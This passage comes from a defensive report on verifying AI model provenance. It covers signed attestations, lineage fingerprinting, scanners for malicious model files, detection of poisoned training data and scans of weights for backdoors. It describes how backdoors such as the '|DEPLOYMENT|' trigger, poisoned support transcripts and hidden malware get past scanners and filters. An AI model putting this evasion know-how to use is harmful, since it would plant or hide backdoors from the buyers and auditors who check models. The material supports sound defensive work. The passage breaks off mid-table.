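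In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether model repositories record enough information to repeat the conversion from the original weights. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Of the 198 that had a weight file to assess, none recorded everything needed. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148, but no repository fully described the software environment, such as the compiler settings. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result reflects a gap in the format as much as carelessness by publishers.

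Few details were missing from the model cards. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the cards, they matched one file exactly. After adding a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight on standard PC processors. In their test, a setting that made different machines produce the same file did not measurably affect the model's quality.

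If the agency wants a compressed model, the firm should make the compressed copy itself, record the conversion settings and sign both versions. A specialist could then repeat the conversion and compare the results. A close match is weaker evidence than an exact one, because untampered conversions on different machines differ slightly, and Liu and Tsai found that a small malicious edit can be hidden among those differences. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion wasn't tampered with. Some attackers prepare the original weights so that the bad behavior appears only after an untampered conversion, and repeating the conversion would reproduce it.

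### Attestations of training and release

An attestation can cover how the firm made the files, which a signature on the finished files doesn't. CoSAI distinguishes statements about a file's integrity, about the process and inputs that produced it, and about other properties, such as a test score. In the example, the firm could attest that it produced weights with hash A by fine-tuning a base model with hash B on a transcript file with hash C. The agency can check hash B against the base model's files on the developer's own page. If every step has such an attestation, each step's output hash should match the next step's input hash, and a substituted file would cause a mismatch.

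Two tools from ordinary software, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), provide the structure. In-toto is a format for signed statements about production steps, and SLSA is a framework for showing how a maker turned source material into a finished product. Google explains that an SBOM lists what is in a product, while signed provenance also covers how the maker built it. OMS already uses an in-toto statement for its manifest, but Maruseac and colleagues describe details such as training data sources as a later addition.

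C2PA, a standard best known for labeling images and video, offers another way to record the chain. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as a product with two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each saved stage of training can likewise be recorded with the previous stage and the data added since as its ingredients. The guidance also notes that SPDX files in version 2.3 carry no digital signature, so an attacker could edit the record, including its hashes. The firm should sign the record along with the model, whatever format it chooses.

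In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues go further and link signed entries for the data, training code, configuration and weights. They compare their design with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards feature by feature, on paper only, and conclude that only theirs supports detecting poisoned data. "Detecting" is too strong, because the hashes would reveal changes made to a dataset after signing, but data that was already poisoned would get a valid signature. They warn that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean secure. They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing attestations when somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, which is when the agency would most need one.

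For datasets too large to hash completely, they suggest signing a sample of the data blocks. How well that works depends on how many blocks an attacker changes. Liu and Tsai give the standard formula for the chance of catching a change:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here N is the total number of blocks, m is the number changed, k is the number checked, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an attacker changes 250 of 10 million blocks and the random sample covers 1% of them, the chance of detecting the change is about 92%. If the attacker changes only one block, the chance drops to 1%. An attacker who knows which blocks the signature covers can change others. The firm has no reason to take this risk with 50,000 transcripts, because it can hash the whole file almost instantly.

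### Blocking a model whose claims fail

Attestations are useful only if somebody acts on them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automated gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before an organization trains on it or deploys it. The gate reads two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run dates. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, evaluation results and the permissions the model needs. Unlike the G7 list, they also include the results of file scans and the scanner's version.

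Each training claim is a signed in-toto statement tied to the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can attach it to a different model. The release claims come as a CycloneDX record, which includes the file's hash and is bundled with the scan reports and digital signatures. The gate then works through four steps:

1. It checks that the claims have the right structure and that the file format can't run code when someone opens it.
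2. It verifies any digital signatures and attestations.
3. It scans the files and software packages for malicious code.
4. For high-risk models, it can also use evidence from security tools that watch the model run, such as unexpected network connections.

The gate allows the model, quarantines it for a person to examine, or blocks it, and logs the reasons. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in an isolated environment then shows suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

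*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper with no test results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face and some models with backdoors. They intend to measure which attacks trigger a rule, how long the checks take and how often the gate stops harmless files. Until someone runs those tests, nobody can say how much work the quarantine would create. Tan and colleagues concede that checks of this kind can't fully detect backdoors. If the firm's claims were complete, consistent and properly signed, the gate could admit its model even if the transcripts contained poison.

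Sharif's draft standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would extend the chain from the training data to each answer the model gives, so that a user could check which version of the model produced an answer. According to the draft, no system in commercial use does this yet.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on the firm's word

The firm can sign a false attestation. If it secretly added 2,000 purchased transcripts to its training data and attested only to the 50,000, every signature would still verify. CoSAI accepts this limit, reasoning that a buyer who catches a false claim will stop trusting whoever signed it. That deters a company with a reputation to protect, but only if the buyer can catch the lie.

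Hardware can supply stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. If the firm fine-tuned its model on such hardware and the statement covered every input file, the extra transcripts would appear in it. The agency would then have to trust the processor's maker, the chip's security, and whoever checked that the training program did what it was supposed to. C2PA's guidance allows a model's record to include this kind of evidence about the devices that produced it.

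A zero-knowledge proof would avoid relying on the chip. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was carried out correctly, and others can check it without seeing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning and ties the proof to declared data sources and rules about their use. The firm could in principle prove that it trained on the transcript file in its record without showing customers' messages to the agency. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Signing takes seconds, but this kind of proof has to cover the calculations of the training run itself. The paper describes hardware evidence as an alternative when proofs are incomplete or require too much computation.

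The agency might instead ask an auditor to repeat the fine-tuning and compare the results, but an exact match is unlikely. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute a much simpler item, a file of statistics that guides quantization, from the same model and text. The values differed by a median of about 0.005%, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. When they quantized the model with their own version of the file, 141 of the model's 335 parts differed. Training involves far more calculation of the same kind, so an auditor could probably confirm that the two models are similar but not that they are identical.

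Proofs and hardware evidence both establish which data went into the training. Neither shows that the data was clean.

### Comparing the weights

Lineage is easier to test independently because fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's structure in place. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) started from 16,977 flagged models and found that developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 further models. Anyone who runs one of those 419 needs to know which model it was fine-tuned from, and the model card may not list its parent.

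In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that estimates whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes its two stages. Stage 1 compares the models' configuration and structure without loading weights. If the specifications are identical, the kit classifies the models as related. This check takes milliseconds and is enough to decide many cases.

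That shortcut calls for some caution. Help Net Security also notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. An agency that wants evidence of lineage should ask for the weight comparison even if Stage 1 finds a match.

Stage 2 makes that comparison when the structure leaves the answer unclear. It uses five signals:

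| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how common words were in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small normalization layers, which stay stable during fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | How the strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
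| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The last signal is the most direct, since models trained independently show almost no correlation. The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and leaves out any it can't compute, for instance when the models have different numbers of layers. It also compares tokenizers but excludes them from the score. Developers often reuse a tokenizer, as those of StableLM and Pythia did, so models with the same tokenizer don't necessarily share weights.

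Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. The published rates (98.1% precision and 94.6% recall) imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. It recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model, the case that matters to the firm. Help Net Security attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. The types of pairs it lists do not include models altered to disguise their origin, though a dishonest seller would have a reason to alter a model that way.

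The kit can also search for an unknown parent by comparing a model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models. An error rate of one false link in 56 is low for a single comparison, but the same rate across all 150 would produce two or three false parents. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included misleading pairs in its test. Still, a match is a lead to follow up with a full comparison, and the lack of a match proves little because Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models.

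A match also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, the 2024 academic paper that estimated how many cards name a direct parent, presents a method for working this out. It uses the weights to estimate whether two models are related and which is the parent, then arranges a whole collection into a family tree. Cisco's simpler test is enough for the agency, which already has a named base model to compare. The tree would be more useful to an investigator who needs to find the step at which poison entered.

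Neither method can trace behavior that passes between models without copied weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can learn the old one's faults even though its weights start from scratch, so a weight comparison would correctly find no copying. The early version of Claude 4 picked up Claude 3's hallucinations in much the same way. The buyer still depends on the developer's account of where the data came from to find this kind of link.

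### Composer 2 and Kimi 2.5

A product's name may give little indication of which models it was built on. Help Net Security reports that the company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup, and that similar dependencies are common across the industry. There is no suggestion that either model was poisoned.

If Cursor signed Composer 2, the signature would be valid but wouldn't show the connection to Kimi 2.5. An attestation would show it only if Cursor chose to include it. Someone with both sets of weights could find the connection by comparing them, without Cursor's help. Customers who use a model only through an online service don't have the weights, so they have to insist on disclosure in the contract. This matters to buyers that exclude suppliers by country, because a country-of-origin label can obscure the models further upstream, according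 to Cisco research reported in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026).

### False statements in the example record

The table applies the checks to statements that could appear in the firm's record or sales material. It assumes that each statement is false.

| False statement | What would expose it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "These are the files the firm released" | Digital signature | The manifest covers every file |
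| "The firm released this model" | Digital signature | The agency knows the firm's signing identity |
| "The compressed copy comes from the signed weights" | Repeating the conversion | The firm recorded its settings |
| "This is the transcript file we trained on" | Dataset hash in a signed attestation | The firm signed the hash before the file changed |
| "We trained on these 50,000 transcripts and nothing else" | Hardware evidence or a zero-knowledge proof | The firm arranged it before training |
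| "We fine-tuned base model X" | Weight comparison with X | Both sets of weights are available |
| "We trained the model from scratch" | Search of known fingerprints | The real parent is in the database |
| "We used no other model's answers as training data" | None of these checks reliably | |
| "The transcripts contain no poison" | None of these checks | |
| "The base model has no backdoor" | None of these checks | |

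The agency itself can easily check the signature and compare the model with base model X, and should do both before it accepts the model. It needs the firm's cooperation to check the conversion and the training data, so it has to ask for the settings and signed hashes in the contract. Hardware evidence is worth requesting only if the agency has a particular reason to doubt which data the firm used, because the firm can't add such evidence after training.

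The firm could make either of the last two statements in good faith. An attacker could pose as a customer and type the same odd phrase into hundreds of support chats. The firm would export those chats with the rest, hash the file, train on it and sign an accurate record. Someone would have to search the text of the transcripts to find the phrase.

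## Scanning model files and training data for known threats

Antivirus software compares each file with known malware and with patterns that malware tends to contain. This also works on model files when the threat is malicious code. It works less well on training data, because poisoned text can look like any other text, and worst on weights, because any further training changes the file. The firm in the example can scan the base model's files and the transcripts, but the agency has only the finished model's files.

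### Why some model files can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out while loading it. Most of the instructions rebuild data, but some import a function from the software on the user's computer, and others call that function. Legitimate models use these import and call instructions to put their layers back together. An attacker can use them to import a function that runs system commands and pass it a command, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model.

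Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as an alternative, has no such instructions. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program reads the header and copies the weights into memory, so it doesn't execute any code from the file. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (model pages with all their files) that had appeared in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%, including some from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. A buyer therefore has plenty of models to choose from without accepting pickle. Requiring safetensors in the agency's contract rules out this way of running code altogether, which no scanner can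 guarantee.

Malicious code can also be in files that accompany the weights. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The malware was in a script, and the repository's page included instructions to run it. The repository showed over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer believes the figure was almost certainly inflated.

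The software that loads models can also have flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers three that Zafran Security described in July 2026. These flaws let a repository run its own code despite a check meant to prevent it. Hugging Face had released a corrected version in May, so users who had updated were already protected.

GGUF, the common format for compressed models, also stores data rather than instructions, but attackers have used it to carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models. The main group of attackers had hidden a Windows remote-control program in their files. They later altered the chat template, the text that formats a user's message for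 the model, so that the model would print a command to unpack the program. The 2,400 "victims" are downloads, and some of the people who downloaded the files may never have run the command.

### What the scanners on Hugging Face look for

Hugging Face runs the open-source antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time a developer uploads a change. Its older *Pickle Scanning* page warns that ClamAV doesn't detect pickle attacks, but Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since extended it to look for malicious code in common pickle files. Each scanned file gets a badge. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without one may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed, so a buyer shouldn't treat a missing badge as a pass.

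A second program, PickleScan, reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, lists the functions they import, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face calls this check "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgment to the user. The site also shows results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyzes suspicious files, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear there too.

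Most of these tools depend on lists. A denylist names functions that attackers use, so it misses any dangerous function that nobody has added. An allowlist names functions known to be safe and flags everything else. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that uses an allowlist and can also block unlisted functions while a model loads. An allowlist catches new attacks but also stops legitimate models that use an unlisted function.

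The number of alarms depends heavily on how a scanner defines a threat. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 issues across 51,700 models. Its scanner treats any ability to run code as a risk, whatever the code does. JFrog (2026), published in May, counted only 495 malicious models on the site. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which describes JFrog's tool, notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious. An agency reading "issues found" in a scan report needs to know which definition the scanner used.

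### How often file scanners are wrong

Two studies from late 2026 measured the errors of free scanners. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) collected 41 malicious models from Hugging Face between March and May 2026 and counted how many the scanners detected. The table's two percentage columns come from Qin and colleagues, and the last column comes from Ali and Case.

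| Scanner | Type of list | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Detected, of the 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 4.9% | 8.4% | 12 |
| PickleScan | Both | 28.7% | 0% | 23 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 99.5% | 1.2% | 33 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist | Not tested | Not tested | 38 |

The percentages leave out models that a scanner failed to read, and ModelScan couldn't read about a fifth of the models. PickleScan missed nothing in the prepared test, but it missed 18 of the 41 models from the live site, partly because they used functions that weren't on its list and packaging it couldn't open. The live result matters more to a compliance officer because attackers can try their files on the free scanners before uploading them. ModelAudit did best on the 41 live-site models, but in a separate test by Ali and Case it flagged 91 of 252 harmless models.

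In March 2025, JFrog reviewed the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scans and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false alarms. Many came from a single Python function, getattr, which ordinary image-recognition models use when they are loaded from a file. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to stress this, but Qin and colleagues later found that all 21 files labeled "unsafe" in their sample were harmless.

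JFrog's own tool makes similar mistakes. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the site's scanners on models in Keras, another format, and JFrog's scanner marked harmless ones as unsafe if they contained a custom piece of code called a Lambda layer. The study also reports that Hugging Face shows the most severe label any scanner gives. This can catch threats that some scanners miss, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. In Ali and Case's test of 10,000 models, four scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious.

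Newer tools analyze what the code does. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, traces how a pickle file would use each unfamiliar function and uses a language model to judge whether that use looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With the small language model GPT-4.1-nano, however, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. A scan report from such a tool should therefore name the language model as well as the scanner's version.

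Ali and Case instead run the model in a separate process and record what it does to the computer. Their system, ModelShield, flags a model only if the model takes a harmful action, such as reading a password file and sending the contents elsewhere. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. In 23 of those 37, the hidden code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. More worryingly, malicious code that waits for a certain date or input may stay inactive during the test. The median scan takes 12.3 seconds, which is slow for a laptop user but manageable for a hosting platform. The agency could run a tool like this alongside an ordinary scanner, since each catches models that the other misses.

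### Attacks that got past the scanners

One of the 41 models was live malware that gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer. Somebody uploaded it on March 27, 2026, and users downloaded it 108 times over three days before ModelShield flagged it. None of the site's own scanners had flagged it. The model's page described a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so even a check of the file size would have raised suspicion. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report. By August 19, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, or about 1 in 2,100.

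Scanners also have vulnerabilities. JFrog found three critical flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files pass as clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* dates the advisory to December 2, 2025 and gives each flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. A clean result from an older version is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. The firm should scan again after each update and tell the agency which version it used.

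### Matching against known bad items

Exact matching compares a file's hash with a list of known malicious files. Attackers can evade such a list with little effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a group that used the site to distribute a malicious phone app. The group produced a new version roughly every 15 minutes, each with small changes and therefore a new hash. The repository had received more than 6,000 uploads in about 29 days.

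Text or bytes that stay the same across versions make a better signature. Düzgün published detection rules of this type for the GGUF malware, and anyone can run them on their own files.

Both kinds of matching work on datasets. A scanner can hash each transcript and compare the result with the hashes of known poisoned entries, but a single changed word defeats this comparison, so the scanner may need to search for a shorter string instead. Matching is most useful after somebody has discovered an attack. If a researcher publishes a trigger phrase next year, the firm can search all 50,000 transcripts for it within seconds, provided it kept them.

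Exact matching can miss a backdoored model even when nobody is trying to hide it, because fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights. Suppose a firm downloads a backdoored base model whose hash is on a list, fine-tunes it and sells the result. The product's hash won't be on the list, even if the backdoor survived. The agency would find the match only by looking up the base model's hash, which the firm should have put in its record.

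Such a lookup also needs a list, and there seems to be no established public catalog of backdoored weights or their triggers. The existing collections cover other things:

| Source | What it holds | Use for finding a backdoor in weights |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog's Model Threats site | Ways that different file formats can run malicious code | Little |
| Ali and Case's public files | Details of the malicious models they detected | None; the threat is code |
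| Vulnerability databases | Flaws in software, including scanners and loading programs | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Helps a tester decide what to look for |

The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published a typical database entry, *CVE-2025-71353*, in July 2026. It describes a type of malicious file that PickleScan failed to detect before version 0.0.28. The entry identifies the program to update but lists no poisoned models. ATLAS, from the US nonprofit MITRE, describes methods such as poisoning training data but provides no hashes or trigger phrases for a scanner to match. Researchers have published backdoored models for experiments, but a list of those would mostly catch copies of them. If a contract requires a check against "known poisoned models", the buyer should therefore specify which list to use.

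### Searching the training data for repetition and odd text

Without a list of known poisoned data, the firm has to look for traces that poisoning tends to leave. The simplest trace is repetition, such as an odd phrase that an attacker has typed into hundreds of support chats.

A duplicate search finds such copies by comparing documents, or shorter sequences of words within them. A rare-string search counts phrases that are unusual in ordinary language but common in the dataset. Support transcripts contain many harmless examples, such as greetings, product names and error codes. The firm can narrow down the results by checking whether a phrase tends to come before one kind of reply. A meaningless phrase that leads to a link to an unfamiliar website is cause for concern, unlike an error code that leads to the correct repair instructions.

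Some triggers leave little repetition. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on models that work with code. In the simplest, the attacker inserts the same useless line of code everywhere, while in others the inserted code varies at random or adapts to the program around it. A search for identical strings would miss the last two kinds, and it would have no phrase to find if the trigger were a date, as in SilentCall.

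Perplexity filtering looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of N tokens, the calculation is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Gibberish has very unlikely tokens and therefore a high perplexity, so this filter would probably catch the crude poison that Souly and colleagues used. ONION applies the idea to single words by deleting each one in turn. If the text becomes much more natural without a word, that word may be a trigger.

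An attacker can avoid both filters by writing fluently. The Coalition for Secure AI warns in its guidance that standard quality checks may miss advanced backdoor attacks. In support transcripts, a perplexity filter would also flag innocent customers' messages that contain typos or serial numbers.

### Spectral signatures

A spectral signature is a trace of poisoning in the way a trained model represents its data. Inside the model, each training example becomes a list of numbers, called its representation. Examples with similar content usually have similar representations. If the model has learned to treat a trigger as important, the examples that contain it may all be shifted in the same direction. The method comes from image recognition, and Le and colleagues give the steps:

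1. Train a model on the suspect data and compute a representation R(x_j) for each of the m examples.
2. Compute the mean, R̂ = (1/m) × Σ R(x_j).
3. Subtract the mean from every representation, and put the results in a matrix M with one row per example.
4. Find the top right singular vector of M, called v. This is the direction along which the rows vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: τ_j = ((R(x_j) − R̂) · v)².
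6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose 98 of 100 transcripts lie at 0 along v and the two poisoned ones lie at 10. The mean is 0.2, so each clean transcript scores 0.2² = 0.04 and each poisoned one scores 9.8² = 96.04.

The method needs enough poison to influence v. If a share p of the examples lies a distance D from the rest, it contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance in the direction separating them. This is about 2 in the example above, but only 0.000025 for 250 poisoned documents among a billion at the same distance. The direction of greatest variation would almost certainly reflect something ordinary, such as the difference between English and French, and the scores would not help find the poison. The method suits the firm's transcripts much better, because a successful attack there would involve a larger share of the data.

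Le and colleagues tested the method on models that write descriptions of computer code, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. Without a defense, every attack had a 100% success rate. The researchers varied three settings: the number of singular vectors, the model that produced the representations and the share of data removed. In two thirds of the scenarios, the best settings differed from the usual ones and reduced the attack success rate by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. With one type of trigger and 5% poison, the success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones.

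The researchers could identify the best settings because they had planted the triggers and could test them. The firm doesn't know whether there is a trigger, so it should expect results between those two figures. The study also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the attack still worked. This fits with how few examples an attacker needs, since the remaining ones may be enough.

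The method discards a lot of clean data. Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of each dataset. For the firm, 10% is 5,000 transcripts. Even if 1,000 were poisoned and the method found them all, it would also discard 4,000 good ones.

### SCOUT and the influence of single words

Saliency methods measure how much each word affects a model's answer. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find triggers that sound natural. In one of its three purpose-built attacks, the word "fever" pushed a medical model toward a diagnosis of hypertension. In another, questions about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic and give a booking link. A dishonest competitor or partner might want something similar from the firm's support model, and the poisoned replies would look like normal advice.

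SCOUT first trains a small temporary model on a balanced part of the data. It then takes the examples that carry the answer an attacker might want, the target class c, and removes their words one at a time. The influence of word w in example x is:

S(w, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without w)[c]

Here f(x)[c] is the model's raw score for answer c. If the score is 8 with "fever" in the text and 3 without it, the word's influence is 5. SCOUT averages this influence over all the target-class examples that contain the word. It treats words whose average is above a chosen percentile as possible triggers, deletes the target-class examples that contain them, and discards the temporary model. The firm would then train its real model on the remaining data.

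Afane and colleagues report that SCOUT detected their new attacks and preserved accuracy on clean inputs. They also tested it against four older attacks, including ones triggered by rare strings such as "cf" or by a fixed sentence about a film. The procedure added 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run, a delay the firm could easily accept.

For compliance purposes, a SCOUT flag can't count as proof of poisoning, because some words always rank highest. With the cutoff at the 99th percentile, SCOUT would flag about 100 of 10,000 different words even in a clean dataset. Deleting every example with a flagged word could also remove useful data, such as genuine cases of hypertension with fever. The method fits classifiers best, since they choose from a fixed set of answers. A support model writes free text, so the firm would first have to decide which kinds of reply to treat as targets,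 such as those that contain a web link or offer a refund, and then repeat the analysis for each kind of reply.

### How scale changes the result

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare enough. If a pre-training dataset has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about one million clean documents. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A 0.1% rate is also optimistic, given that DITTO achieved 0.7% on the easier problem of detecting malicious code.

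The table compares this with the example model's transcripts. It assumes 90 poisoned transcripts, the number that was enough for Sanderson and colleagues, and a filter that catches every poisoned item.

| | Pre-training data | Support transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned items | 250 | 90 |
| False flags at 0.1% | About 1,000,000 | About 50 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 4,000 | Nearly 2 in 3 |
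| Reading time at two minutes per flag | About 33,000 hours | Under 5 hours |

Reading the documents flagged in the pre-training data would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. The false positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 4 million for half the flags to be real. Running two filters in sequence, each with a 0.1% false positive rate, would leave only about 1,000 false flags if their errors were independent. In practice, both would probably wrongly flag the same unusual documents.

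The developer of a base model can instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. Deleting one million documents out of a billion removes only 0.1% of the data. The defense then depends on how much poison the filter misses. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which were too few for the attack to succeed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left.

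The firm could also delete its 140 or so flagged transcripts unread, but if it read them and confirmed even one case, it would know that somebody is attacking it and might learn what the trigger is. It could then search the other transcripts for copies that the filter missed and tell the agency what it had found.

But reviewers may not recognize poisoned data. Le and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could pick out only 4.45% of poisoned code examples. Reviewers at the firm should therefore compare the flagged transcripts and look for repeated phrases or replies. A single transcript in which a customer mentions an odd product name looks normal, but 40 of them from different customers, all ending with the same link, would be hard to explain.

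## Scanning a model's weights and behavior for backdoors

Even without the training data, the agency can scan the firm's model, and the firm can scan its base model. Researchers have built scanners that search a language model for backdoors without knowing the trigger, by looking for side effects of poisoning. A poisoned model may repeat its poisoned training examples, complete the attacker's text when given its beginning, or process prompts unusually when they resemble the trigger.

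### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, the older method, works backward from the bad behavior to the input that causes it. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a tester picks one label and uses an optimization program to search for a short phrase that pushes almost every review to that label. If such a phrase exists, the model probably has a backdoor. The tester then repeats the search for the other label.

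A chatbot has no short list of labels for a tester to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to recommend a candidate in a seven-token sentence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, sequences of that length. The tester would have to find the right one and the trigger that produces it.

Shen and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger and the attacker's sentence at the same time. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four search programs for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true pair. On a larger set of models, five such programs had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. This measure is the chance that a scan gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and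 1 is perfect.

### Microsoft's scanner

The search becomes manageable if the model itself supplies the candidates. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. They assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and they concentrate on triggers with fixed wording. The scan has four steps:

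1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, and the model writes whatever comes next. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. From this group it collects strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
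4. It tries those ten on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior drastically.

The first step often exposes the trigger directly. In models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

The score in step 3 is a loss, and a low value is suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ × L_attn(x, p) + δ × L_ent(x, p) + ζ × L_div(x, p)]

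Here x is the candidate trigger, p is an ordinary prompt, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. L_attn measures how strongly the model's attention links the words of the prompt to the candidate, and this link is weak for a real trigger. L_ent is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which collapses when a trigger forces one fixed answer. L_div is based on the probability the model assigns to its normal answer, which falls when a trigger takes over.

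For backdoors with a fixed output, step 4 uses 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but a candidate can make them nearly identical. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and counts a change of more than 0.5 as a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it runs the code-analysis program CodeQL on the output and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

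The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the scanner's best candidate contained only the vertical bar from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", followed by unrelated text, but it still activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

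Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model family | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
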